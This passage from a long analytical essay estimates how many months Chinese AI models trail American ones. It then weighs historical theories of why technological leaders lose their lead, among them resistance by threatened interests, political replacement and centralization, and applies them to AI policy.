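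To convert a gap in score into a gap in time, we need to know how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On scaling01's figures, K3 was about 4.5 points behind Fable 5. That gap is a little under four months at 14 points a year, and nine months at 6 points a year, the pace of non-reasoning models.

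### Models that companies have not released

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test, and a company's best model may be one it hasn't released. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although this may not have been the final version. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, under a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, which has nearly the same estimated Epoch score, followed in June. Anthropic could therefore be said to have reached this level of capability in February, April or June, depending on whether one counts internal use, restricted access or the later launch.

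Whether this changes the lag depends on whether the lag is measured backward or forward. Most published figures look backward and measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. K3 was well short of Mythos Preview, so adding Mythos Preview leaves K3's backward lag unchanged. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which depends heavily on whether the hidden model is counted. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement.

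Chinese companies may be holding models back too. But scaling01 suspects that American companies were doing so more in mid-2026, because of legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous abilities, and that their longer safety testing could add another month. If so, public comparisons understate the American lead, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### Has the lag changed since 2023?

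Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. Epoch's figures show a lag of four to 14 months, which does not support a change that large. The estimates below, in months and ordered by date, suggest a smaller improvement. For GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag is the time between the release dates of the two models.

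| Period | Source | What the comparison covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 7 on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, estimated Epoch score | 4.4–5.3 |
| October 2026 | UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking only | About 4 |

The last row comes from UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, dated 8 December 2026. K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models, the strongest of which are now Chinese, lagged in hacking by six to ten months for most of 2025 and by four to seven months in July 2026. It judges that the gap has "broadly held" since then.

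The lag probably narrowed by two or three months between spring and autumn 2026. The table may overstate the narrowing, because each row uses a different method and the last row covers only one skill.

American companies then released several stronger models in November. On the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best American score rose from 58 to 65 in a little over a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one point to 47. The gap grew from 12 points to 18, this time with the same tests throughout, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on 8 December. This may not be a lasting reversal, because companies release models in bursts and a single Chinese release could recover several points. The gap also can't yet be expressed in months, but China's best score in December was below America's best in October, which implies a lag of more than a month on this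 index and possibly a much longer one.

According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months in 2026. At that pace, a follower six months behind the leader can handle tasks only about a third as long.

### What a forecaster can do with a lag

These figures help predict how soon Chinese companies will match what American companies have already released. The lag has usually been less than a year since 2023, and about half a year in 2026. The figures are much less useful for predicting whether a Chinese model will take first place. No Chinese model led Epoch's index in the three years to the end of 2025, but a leader with a 63% chance of losing first place each year would still keep it for three years about 5% of the time. The size of the lag makes a risk that high unlikely, though it does not rule out a sudden change.

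A lag can have several causes. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that China gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down.

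Whether Chinese companies would overtake American companies that paused depends on how much of their progress comes from learning from American models. If most of it does, they would close in and then slow down, since there would be little left to copy. If their progress is mainly homegrown, they would keep going at roughly the same speed and pass the American companies within months. Either case would have produced a lag of about seven months up to now.

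## Do threatened interests and institutions end technological leads?

Mokyr proposed that Cardwell's law arises because people who lose from a new technique try to stop it through politics. They have little hope of stopping it in the market, because customers buy the cheaper cloth no matter who wove it. They turn to licensing, safety rules, tariffs, control of schooling, strikes or arson.

Resistance works best when the losers have a valuable skill to protect, live close together and already have an organization. Its success also depends on which side the government takes. Parliament banned the gig mill, a cloth-finishing machine, in 1551 and lifted the ban only in 1809, after heavy lobbying by both sides. Workers resisted machines in Britain as well as elsewhere, so Mokyr thinks Britain's advantage in the Industrial Revolution came from a government that consistently sided with innovators.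 In France, by contrast, armourers fought Honoré Blanc's attempt to make muskets from interchangeable parts, and the method became known as the American System.

Successful innovators can later resist innovation themselves. Scribes' guilds fought the printing press in the 1460s and soon lost. The printers' guilds then kept the design of the press almost unchanged until the Industrial Revolution, and in 1772 the master printers of Basel took legal action to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

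In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the American economist Mancur Olson attributed national decline to groups like these. Lobbies form slowly, because each member benefits whether or not he pays, but they seldom dissolve. A country with a long peace therefore accumulates unions, cartels and trade associations that fight over shares of income and slow the adoption of new methods. Olson argued that war and occupation had eliminated such groups in Germany and Japan, which then grew quickly, while undefeated Britain grew slowly.

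The post-war evidence is weak because Germany and Japan also had a large stock of American technology to copy. The United States is harder for Olson's theory to explain. No foreign power has occupied it and its lobbies are old and numerous, yet its inventions per head rose for more than two centuries, according to figures from Buera and colleagues.

A more general objection is that rising countries also resisted new technology. Mokyr concedes this. German blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors formed a coalition against the car, which Germans had invented, and by 1914 Germany made and owned far fewer cars than France or Britain. Yet Germany was overtaking Britain in steel and chemicals at the time. To show that resistance cost Britain its lead, a historian would need evidence that Britain had more of it than its rivals, not just a list of blocked British machines. The engineer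 Joseph Whitworth did make such a comparison in 1854, reporting that British workers were far more hostile to new machines than American workers because the British were more skilled, better organized and less mobile. But one visitor's report is weak evidence for a theory of national decline, and Mokyr does not claim that resistance was the main cause.

### When does a ruler block a technology?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that the prospect of losing money is not enough on its own to make a group block a new technology, because a group that keeps political power can tax the winners and take a share of the gains. British landowners accepted industrialization even though it hurt land values, and the House of Lords protected their position until the early twentieth century. In Acemoglu and Robinson's view, rulers fear that a new technology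 will help someone replace them, which they call the political replacement effect.

In their model, a ruler taxes an economy with output A. The ruler first decides whether to adopt a free new technology that would raise output to αA, where α is greater than 1. The cost of replacing the ruler, as a share of output, is then drawn at random, and the citizens decide whether to replace the ruler. A new ruler always adopts the technology.

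The parameter μ is the ruler's advantage over challengers, so a low μ means strong political competition. The parameter γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of that advantage the technology would destroy. If the ruler adopts the technology, the replacement cost is equally likely to fall anywhere from μ − ½ to μ + ½. If the ruler refuses, the range is γμ − ½ to γμ + ½, which is higher when γ exceeds 1 because the ruler keeps the advantage that adoption would have destroyed.

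Citizens replace a ruler who adopted only if the cost is below zero, which can happen if the ruler is incompetent. They replace a ruler who refused if the cost is below α − 1, the gain from getting the technology under a successor. So the ruler's chance of survival is ½ + μ after adopting and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after refusing, with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. A surviving adopter taxes an economy α times as large. The ruler therefore adopts when

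α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

Suppose the technology raises output by 10% and γ is 3.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Survival if the ruler adopts | Survival if the ruler refuses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fierce competition) | 50% | 40% | Adopts |
| 0.2 (some security) | 70% | 100% | Blocks |
| 0.5 (complete security) | 100% | 100% | Adopts |

With these numbers, the ruler blocks the technology whenever μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41. A ruler facing fierce competition adopts it because refusing would make losing office more likely, and a completely secure ruler adopts it because it poses no threat. A ruler between these extremes blocks it because they are safe now but would not be after adopting it.

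Whether rulers block a technology also depends on how much it raises output. If γ stays at 3, no ruler blocks a technology that raises output by more than about 30%. This result weakens when holding office brings income that does not grow with the economy, such as feudal dues. Adopting the technology puts that income at risk without increasing it, so rulers with a lot of it are more likely to block. An educated workforce makes blocking less likely, because it raises what the ruler can gain from industry.

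Acemoglu and Robinson then add a foreign enemy that is more likely to invade successfully if the country is technologically backward. In the example above, a strong foreign threat shrinks the range of μ in which the ruler blocks from 0.08–0.41 to about 0.11–0.33. So rivalry makes blocking less likely but does not rule it out. A ruler with μ at 0.2 still blocks, because the danger at home outweighs the danger from abroad.

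The historical cases fit this pattern well. American politicians competed for a broad electorate, and 56% of adult white men voted in the 1828 presidential election. Prussia's landed nobles opposed industry in the eastern provinces before 1848. They dropped much of their opposition once an alliance with industrialists had secured their power. Nicholas I of Russia (reigned 1825–1855) allowed only one railway line. After Russia lost the Crimean War, his successor built many railways, and the old elite's fears came true in the revolution of 1905. Japan's rulers had severely restricted foreign trade but began to industrialize after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

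But Acemoglu and Robinson assign each country its μ after the fact. Because Britain and the United States both industrialized, they count Britain's elite as secure and American politicians as insecure. Their model predicts adoption at both extremes, so it can fit almost any success. The changes within Russia and Japan after a foreign shock are better evidence, because each country and its elite were largely the same before and after. Most of the cases also concern followers refusing techniques that others already had. Russia and Austria-Hungary had no technological lead to lose, so they help explain why countries stay behind but are much weaker evidence about why a leader falls.

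### Islamic science and Ottoman printing

Chaney's study of medieval authors comes closest to a quantitative test on a former leader. He hypothesizes that from the eleventh century conservative religious scholars gained power over secular officials, who had funded mathematics and translation, and then discouraged subjects that weakened the scholars' authority. The scholars took control of education through madrasas, colleges of religious law. The table gives the share of authors in each group, by the century in which they died.

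| Century of death | Scientists | Secular officials | Madrasa affiliation | Religious title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 4.0% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Eleventh | 3.0% | 8.2% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Twelfth | 2.7% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| Thirteenth | 3.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 33.3% |
| Fourteenth | 2.0% | 1.6% | 7.8% | 42.8% |
| Fifteenth | 1.4% | 0.9% | 7.2% | 46.1% |

The pattern over five centuries fits the hypothesis, but the fit is much weaker century by century. The first large fall in the share of scientists came in the eleventh century, when hardly any authors had a madrasa affiliation and the share of secular officials was at its peak. In the thirteenth century, the share with religious titles quadrupled while the share of scientists rose slightly. Chaney suggests that madrasa affiliation lags behind the real change in power because colleges take time to build and staff. That could explain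 the eleventh century, but the thirteenth remains hard to reconcile with the hypothesis.

The geographic evidence is stronger. The new institutions spread from east to west, and the first madrasa in Muslim Spain appeared only in the fourteenth century. In the eastern Islamic world, the share of scientists was already statistically significantly lower in the eleventh century than before 1000, while in the west the fall became significant only in the fifteenth. Chaney argues that this timing also counts against the Crusades and the Mongol invasions as explanations. However, the difference between the regions is significant only at the 10% level, and Chaney accepts that the data cannot isolate a cause.

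He also found that, in a catalogue compiled in seventeenth-century Anatolia, commentaries on earlier works rose from under 10% of books written before 1000 to about a third of those written in the fifteenth century. This rise is consistent with religious leaders rewarding the repetition of approved knowledge, but it could also happen in any tradition with a growing stock of classics to explain.

The Ottoman Empire's slow adoption of the printing press is the best-known example of blocking, but a more doubtful one. Europeans had the press from about 1450, but the first Ottoman press for Turkish in Arabic script did not open until 1727. *The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) explains the delay with a model similar to the replacement model. Ottoman sultans relied on religious authorities for legitimacy, and printing would have weakened those authorities, so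 the sultans restricted it until they had other sources of legitimacy. They adopted new military technology quickly because guns did not undermine the clergy.

Historians have challenged the evidence that the Ottomans deliberately suppressed printing. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, finds that the story of two sultans banning printing began as a rumour among early modern Europeans, which nineteenth-century Ottomans and later historians repeated. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that religious scholars helped to run the press. The chief religious authority appointed three of them to check the accuracy of the first printed books and a fourth to oversee proofreading. Senior judges revived the press after its founder died.

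Başaran's evidence mostly begins in 1727, so it cannot explain the 277 years before that. The ruling that allowed the press excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and the interpretation of the Quran, which were the religious scholars' own subjects. If there was no ban, low demand for printed books or the appeal of handwritten ones could account for much of the delay. Religious authority appears to have shaped what the Ottomans printed, but its part in the delay remains unproven.

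### Clans and corporations

The other main institutional explanation starts from how people cooperated when states were weak, and does not depend on anyone blocking new technology. Greif, Mokyr and Tabellini set it out in *The Great Divergence and the Great Reversal*, a summary of their 2025 book. From about the year 1000, Chinese families relied increasingly on clans, groups with a common ancestor that schooled and insured their members and settled disputes. Europeans came to rely on what Greif and colleagues call corporations: guilds, monasteries, universities and self-governing towns, in which unrelated people cooperated under formal rules. This difference was more or less fully established by 1500.

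A corporation can admit strangers, grow and outlive its founders, and its members can leave. European corporations bargained with kings for rights of self-government, which limited what kings could do, and universities and scientific academies gave scholars a home outside the state. Chinese clans also ran schools, but these prepared boys for the imperial civil service examinations. Clans kept production within households that shared the work, which gave people less reason to invent labour-saving machines.

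The evidence is a comparison of two civilizations over a thousand years, supported by studies that associate strong kinship ties with less trust in strangers and less individualism. Comparing two cases cannot separate the effect of clans from that of everything else that differed, including geography and the size of the state. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz dated the divergence to after 1750 and attributed it largely to Europe's luck with coal and the Americas. Timing is also a problem for the clan theory. China's technological lead peaked while clans were spreading under the Song, and Broadberry and colleagues estimate that its richest region stayed close to Europe's richest country until about 1700.

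If the theory is right, it describes a process that takes centuries, and it cannot date the loss of a lead to within a hundred years. It has also been hard to apply to modern China. Greif and colleagues argue that kinship networks helped the economy grow after Mao's death by standing in for reliable courts and banks. Gaddo (2026), reviewing their book *Two Paths to Prosperity*, finds its treatment of present-day China hurried and distinguishes catching up from sustained innovation at the frontier, which is the distinction that matters for AI.

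### Where resistance could slow American AI

The country with the best models needs researchers, chips, electricity and permission to train. Using those models across the economy requires the cooperation of hospitals, schools, courts and employers. People whose jobs are under threat have the most influence over this wider use.

Occupational licensing is an example. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing psychotherapy, while allowing licensed therapists to use it for administrative work. The law protects therapists from a cheap competitor and may also protect patients from bad advice. These motives are hard to separate. Mokyr mentions that American meatpackers in the 1880s pushed for federal inspection laws to fend off the effects of refrigerated railway cars. But a therapy law does not stop a company from training its next model. Such restrictions would slow frontier research only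 if they became common enough to cut the revenue that pays for it.

Opposition to data centers could do more damage, because it affects the supply of compute. Like Mokyr's successful resisters, neighbours live close together and each has something definite to lose, such as water, quiet or cheap electricity, while the benefits go to people elsewhere. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data center project, and the developer then pursued it outside the city limits. A single refusal like this mostly changes where a data center is built. To slow the growth of the country's total compute by much, opposition would have to be widespread or worsen the shortage of grid connections everywhere.

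State laws can also apply directly to the developers of frontier models, and their effect depends on what they require. A company that must publish its safety plans and report serious accidents can still do its research. A licence requirement for training, a limit on compute or heavy liability for misuse could delay a model by months. scaling01 suspected that legal uncertainty was holding back American releases, but that uncertainty would delay training much less than these restrictions would.

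In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens always want the new technology, so competition for votes leads to adoption. But in Pew Research Center surveys from 2023 to 2025, about half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI. If enough voters punish politicians for welcoming AI, strong political competition will push politicians towards restricting it, and the nineteenth-century United States would be a misleading precedent. Mokyr's account suggests that a mild worry shared by half the country is politically weaker than the anger of one town or profession, so public concern probably won't seriously restrict research unless an organized group takes it up.

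The model also assumes that the technology is good for everyone except the ruler. Mokyr grants that resistance sometimes prevents damage, and cites asbestos and leaded petrol as technologies whose harms probably exceeded their benefits. If frontier AI carries a substantial risk of catastrophe, a government that slows it may be serving its citizens well. That matters a great deal in deciding whether to slow down, but a six-month pause delays the leader by six months whatever the reason for it.

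### Party control in China

In the model, rulers are more likely to block a technology when holding office brings large rewards, as it does in a one-party state. We can't tell from the model whether the Communist Party is secure enough to adopt AI without fear, or only secure enough to have something to lose. The party's behaviour is better evidence. Chinese companies have released AI models within months of the American frontier, many of them open-weight, so the party has not blocked the technology as a whole.

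A government can want AI in its factories and army but fear it as a source of information. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", but exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. This resembles how the Ottomans treated guns and books, and how the Prussian state in the early nineteenth century favoured industry with military uses but was suspicious of railways.

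Selective control is less damaging than a ban, but it may still hinder innovation at the frontier. Mokyr told Orlando, in *Why Europe and China Took Different Paths*, that hierarchical systems can mobilize resources and improve existing technology but struggle with radical, unforeseen innovation, because state control of knowledge favours what is useful to those in power. Chinese AI companies have so far mostly adopted approaches that American companies introduced, which is compatible with Mokyr's view but equally compatible with a shortage of chips. A Chinese company that introduced a major new method and used it to stay ahead would be strong evidence against his view.

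### Mokyr's four conditions

In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) listed four things that matter most for generating new useful knowledge. The most talented people must be rewarded for discovery and not punished for challenging accepted views. Ideas need an open market in which no single buyer or seller has too much power. Creative people must be free to move to where they are most productive. Government should be neither too controlling nor too absent.

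The list is a historian's generalization from Europe between 1450 and 1750, not a tested formula. China and the United States both do well on rewards, since successful AI researchers can become rich in either country. China fails the second condition in politics and much of the social sciences, though the party has less to control in the mathematics of training a model. American AI also has a problem with the second condition, because a few companies control most of the compute and publish less than universities do. Both governments put pressure on the third condition, the movement of scientists.

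The fourth is the hardest to judge, since Mokyr gives no measure of the right amount of government. Institutions have usually adapted to new technology, but slowly, and he doubts they can keep up when change is accelerating. He also fears populism, hostility to immigrants and economic nationalism. The last of these is partly a product of international rivalry.

### Does rivalry protect the leader?

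In Acemoglu and Robinson's replacement model, a foreign threat makes rulers less likely to block new technology. Competition between the United States and China is the obvious modern equivalent, since it gives both governments a reason to let their AI companies keep advancing. The comparison is imperfect because the threat in the model is an invasion that removes the ruler from power, while an American president whose country fell to second place in AI would lose prestige and perhaps an election.

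Rivalry should do much more to prevent a national ban on AI training than to prevent many local refusals, unless the national government overrides the states. In the model, the ruler who blocks the technology is the one the invader overthrows. But a city council that turns away a data center, or a state board that protects therapists from AI competition, would suffer almost none of the harm if China took the lead.

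Small slowdowns matter more in AI than they did in the historical cases, because the lead is so short. Suppose that the United States is six months ahead, that both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed, and that resistance slows American progress by 10%. China would catch up in five years, or in two and a half if the slowdown were 20%. Victorian Britain went through decades of hostile unions and mediocre schools before it lost first place, but an AI leader would not have that long. The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep their pace when American ones slowed down, which is less likely if much of their progress comes from copying.

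## Does political centralization end technological leads?

Opponents of a new technique do the most damage when a single government can enforce their wishes everywhere. Many historians, including Mokyr, therefore argue that Europe benefited from its division into rival states and that China suffered from its unity. In Europe, a rejected inventor or an outspoken thinker could move to another state. A European ruler's bad decision harmed mainly his own country and benefited his neighbours, whereas in a unified empire the court's refusal was final and its mistakes affected everyone.

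If each government has an even chance of blocking a useful technique, and governments decide independently, then a single empire blocks it half the time, while five rival states all block it only about 3% of the time (½ to the fifth power). Once one of the five adopts it, the others have to copy it or fall behind.

However, political division protects a technique without protecting the country that leads in it. Whichever of the five states is ahead still has an even chance of blocking the technique and losing its place. Broadberry and Zhai (2025) show in *Innovation and the Great Divergence* that first place in income per head within Europe passed from Italy to the Netherlands and then to Britain. European techniques kept improving during these changes. The competing-states argument can therefore explain how a continent keeps advancing, but it gives no reason to expect any one country there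 to stay first.

### The end of the Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent seven large fleets under Admiral Zheng He to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The court then stopped the voyages and later restricted the building of ocean-going ships. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond blamed a struggle between court factions, whose outcome halted fleets across the whole country. He contrasted this with Columbus, who got ships from the Spanish monarchs after the king of Portugal and several others had refused him.

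Historians dispute why the voyages ended. Some think cost and defence mattered more than factional rivalry. The fleets were expensive and earned little, and the main military threat came from the Mongols, who captured a Ming emperor in 1449. The government had also restored the Grand Canal in the 1410s, so it could ship grain to Beijing by inland water and needed fewer seagoing transports. If these historians are right, the court made a defensible budget decision.

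Historians also dispute how much effect the decision to end the voyages had. The dynasty had banned private overseas trade in 1371, before the voyages began, but smugglers evaded the ban for almost two centuries, and in 1567 the court legalized much of the trade. Chinese merchants kept sailing to Southeast Asia. Even the loss of shipbuilding technique is uncertain, because the official history gives the largest ships a length of well over 100 metres, which many specialists think impossible for a wooden hull.

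Timing is a bigger problem for the view that China's technological decline began with this decision. Broadberry and Zhai find no significant growth in total factor productivity between the 1120s and the 1620s. If that is right, China's slowdown began about three centuries before the last fleet returned. The end of the voyages shows that an emperor could stop a state programme with one order, but it is a poor explanation of why China lost its lead.

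### Counting Chinese inventions

Yasheng Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has tried to test the argument with data. Over six years, he, several Chinese colleagues and some 40 research assistants turned the volumes of Needham and his collaborators into a database, as he explained in ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*. They added a history of science and technology by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The database has 10,350 entries from the fifth century BC to the nineteenth century AD, according to Jesus College, Cambridge's lecture summary *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023). Huang counted the inventions in each period, weighting them equally, and divided by the population.

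This measure of inventions per head peaks between 220 and 581, when China was divided after the fall of the Han dynasty and before reunification under the Sui. Huang sees that period as China's "European moment", with rival kingdoms, competing religions and talented people who could move. He finds a decline from the sixth to the thirteenth century and a further decline after that. SCCEI's *Lessons of History*, a Stanford summary of another lecture, claims that these declines were "correlated, and potentially causally linked" with empire and ideological conformity.

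Huang's proposed mechanism is the civil service examination system, or *keju*, which the Sui dynasty organized in the late sixth century. Only men competed for imperial government posts, in written tests on a set body of learning. Examiners in the early rounds did not know whose paper they were marking, and Huang and Clair Yang found no effect of family background on scores in those rounds. Candidates from rich families did worse in the final round, where the emperor presided. Huang attributes this to emperors not wanting officials with an independent base of power.

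He believes this system damaged invention in two ways. In the China Leadership Monitor, he argues that years of preparation trained boys not to question doctrine, and that the prospect of office drew the ablest people away from science and commerce. An empire where office is the only attractive career can lose inventors to it even if no one suppresses their ideas.

The examinations are also easy to blame. *The Chinese Civil Examinations* (De Weerdt, 2022) describes how intellectuals in the early twentieth century made them a symbol of Chinese backwardness. Huang himself credits them with raising literacy, including among the mothers who taught their sons, and thinks this helped East Asian economies grow quickly in the twentieth century.

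### Was divided China really more inventive?

The database depends on what Needham chose to record. In The China Project's podcast interview *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), Huang was asked whether an invention counts simply because Needham says so, and he replied that he had no independent ability to second-guess him. A list like this probably also favours early periods, because a basic device such as the wheelbarrow can be invented only once, and later improvements are less likely to get an entry. Debin Ma, an economic historian at Oxford, objected in the Taipei Times (2024) that the database mixes disparate inventions, varying definitions and unclear categories.

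Weighting every invention equally is also a problem, because gunpowder then counts for no more than a minor tool. Huang says he has since built a measure of importance, and that the period of division still comes first when major inventions count for more. This offers only a little reassurance until other researchers can examine his weights.

Population, the other half of the calculation, is uncertain for a period of war and migration. If China had a quarter more people between 220 and 581 than historians estimate, Huang's score for the period is a quarter too high. Participants in the Cambridge discussion raised both this objection and the one about weights.

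War could also explain the peak, since divided states fight and pay for new weapons. Huang answers that demand for weapons does not create the people who can invent them, and that a later period of division, from 907 to 960, had no burst of invention. He concedes that those 53 years may have been too few. He plans to count military and civilian inventions separately, which would be a much better test.

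The Song dynasty is the hardest case for the theory. Huang credits it with three of China's four most famous inventions (gunpowder, printing and the compass), although he describes it as a unified empire moving towards a single ideology. He admits that it "does present a challenge". Broadberry and Zhai find positive productivity growth under the Northern Song, and list coke-smelted iron, seed drills and better water control for rice among the improvements. *Two Millennia of Chinese Economic Growth* (2025), which estimates output back to 220 BC, dates the peak in Chinese income per head to about the year 1000. The table compares the two kinds of evidence.

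| Period | Political condition | Inventions per head (Huang) | Productivity growth (Broadberry and Zhai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220–581 | Divided | Peak | No estimate |
| 980s–1120s, Northern Song | Mostly unified | Lower | Positive |
| 1400–1620, Ming | Unified | Lower still | Slightly negative |
| 1620s–1690s, Ming to Qing | Civil war, then reunification | Low | Positive |
| 1690s–1840s, Qing | Unified | Low | Clearly negative |

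The seventeenth-century figure seems to support Huang, because productivity rose while the empire was breaking up. But Broadberry and Zhai attribute the rise mostly to the deaths of about a quarter of the population, which left more land for each survivor and encouraged less labour-intensive methods. Unity returned under the early Qing emperors and productivity fell, but population growth could explain the fall instead.

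A defender of the theory could reply that the Song shared the region with the Liao and Western Xia states, fought both of them, and had reason to fear falling behind. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since an empire with strong neighbours could then count as unified or divided depending on how inventive it was. Huang's own periods have the reverse problem, because his broad peak era runs for a thousand years from the fourth century BC and includes more than four centuries when China was a unified empire under the Qin and Han.

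*What Rose and Fell in Imperial China?* (2025), by the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui, critiques Huang's account of state strength, examinations and inventiveness. In a 2005 book, Hui rejected the idea that China was destined for authoritarian rule under one empire, and she considered Europe's division contingent too. If China's unity came and went partly by chance, comparing its unified and divided periods is a fairer test of whether unity caused stagnation than if some deeper cause produced both. But China switched between unity and division only a few times in two thousand years, and religion, population and trade changed along with those switches.

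The narrowing of the examination curriculum may fit the evidence better than political unity does. Song philosophers developed Neo-Confucianism, a stricter form of Confucian thought. The Mongol Yuan dynasty then built the examinations around it, and the Ming kept that change. This would put the damage after the thirteenth century, when Broadberry and Zhai also find stagnation, and would be consistent with the Song being both unified and inventive. On this account, invention can continue for centuries under a centralized state, until the state uses its power to impose one way of thinking.

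### Why China unified and Europe did not

To test the theory without relying on dates within Chinese history, researchers need something that made some regions unite and others stay divided. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) examines Diamond's suggestion that mountains, forests and indented coasts kept Europe divided. An obvious objection is that mountains cover over 37% of modern China but little more than 10% of Europe.

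The researchers divided the world into small cells and used data on each cell's terrain, climate and farmland. In their model, states fight their neighbours, and chance affects both when wars start and who wins. They simulated many histories and recorded how often large states emerged. With real topography, China tended to unify and Europe tended to stay divided, even when the researchers ignored differences in land quality. Europe's mountains separate several core regions of similar size, while China's lie mostly in the south and west, away from one vast northern plain. Even without the mountains, the location of good farmland produced the same contrast. The two regions moved towards unity at the same pace only when the researchers removed both influences.

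The model has no inventors, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues take the link from political division to innovation from Mokyr and other historians without testing it. Their result does rule out the possibility that inventive societies kept themselves divided, because the mountains existed before those societies did. But the same geography could have affected European technology in other ways, such as through sea trade.

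Political division alone is not enough to produce an industrial revolution either. Southeast Asia, they note, was split into many tiny, fragile states and did not have one. The theory therefore requires states large enough to pay for universities and armies but small enough to have rivals, a condition that fits Europe partly because historians derived it from Europe. *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?*, from The Scholar's Stage, says scholars should test theories of representative government on more state systems than China's and Europe's, and theories of invention need the same wider testing.

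*Unified China and Divided Europe* argues that centralization gave China lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but left it more exposed to occasional disasters. If the same pattern holds for technology, a centralized country would do very well under good decisions and very badly under bad ones, rather than always inventing less. That would make long forecasts about it less certain.

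### Catching up and moving ahead

According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, Frey's *How Progress Ends* argues that central management is best for "exploiting low-hanging technological fruit" and catching up, while decentralized systems are better at finding new directions. A country that is catching up knows what it wants to copy, so it benefits from a central authority that can raise money, build at scale and make everyone use the same standard. At the frontier nobody knows which approach will work, so many independent attempts are worth more than one large one.

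Frey's examples include nineteenth-century Prussia, which used industrial integration to rival Britain, and the United States of the same period, where individual inventors patented an extraordinary range of ideas. His main warning is the Soviet Union, which he writes spent more on research and had more scientists than the United States during the Cold War, but offered few ways to put a new invention to use. According to the review, the Soviet growth figures are doubtful because they rest largely on party claims. If so, the Soviet case is weaker evidence that central planning helps countries catch up, though the Soviet Union still failed later at the technological frontier.

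Frey thinks both current leaders are moving in the wrong direction. In China, party organizations now operate in more than 70% of private companies, and the party has bought "golden shares" in Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which develop AI. In the United States, he told Science|Business, large companies buy young rivals to shut them down, lobby regulators and employ a growing share of inventors. He also said that the country's complicated system of tariff exemptions rewards political skill over technical skill.

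Some evidence does not fit this diagnosis well. Frey says productivity growth has slowed globally, including in Europe, where he thinks lobbyists have captured governments less deeply. If productivity growth slowed in the United States, China and Europe despite their very different politics, American oligopoly and Chinese party control cannot be the whole explanation.

Frey's pessimism also relied on a low opinion of language models, which he wrote "show no signs of original thinking". That judgment is out of date. In October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...", October 2026). This weakens Frey's forecast of stagnation, because a society that has machines capable of original research may need fewer independent inventors to keep advancing. His argument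 about search is unaffected, since people still choose which kinds of AI to develop.

### Competing companies under one party

Frey's theory implies that Chinese AI should do well while it is catching up and struggle to take the lead. The record so far fits, but a shortage of chips would explain it equally well. The same is true of Mokyr's similar view of hierarchical systems.

Chinese AI is also developed by competing companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and larger firms such as Alibaba, rather than by a single state programme. Huang sees a similar pattern in China's growth after 1978. Chinese regions duplicated one another's industries and competed under the political control of one party, while Soviet regions each had their own speciality and so did not compete. He thinks this is why China outperformed the Soviet Union by so much.

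Competition of this kind protects against technical mistakes but not political ones. Suppose that each company independently has a 50% chance of abandoning a promising line of research, and that the government has a 10% chance of forbidding it. With five companies, the research continues 87% of the time. Adding companies cannot raise this above 90%, because the government can stop them all.

The United States has the opposite weakness. Its government has less power to block research, but only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government has a 2% chance of forbidding a line of research and each company that can afford it has an independent 50% chance of pursuing it. With three such companies, the research continues 86% of the time, and with five, 95%. Losing two competitors can therefore reduce the chance that research continues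 as much as a substantial rise in political control.

The calculation also assumes that companies decide independently. Frey complains that excitement about language models has closed off other interesting avenues in AI. If all three American leaders are making the same technical bet, they count for little more than one company. But American companies have often pursued what a rival neglected. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI turned it into a popular product. Frey suspects that Google held back because it feared for its search business.

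### The Pentagon and Anthropic

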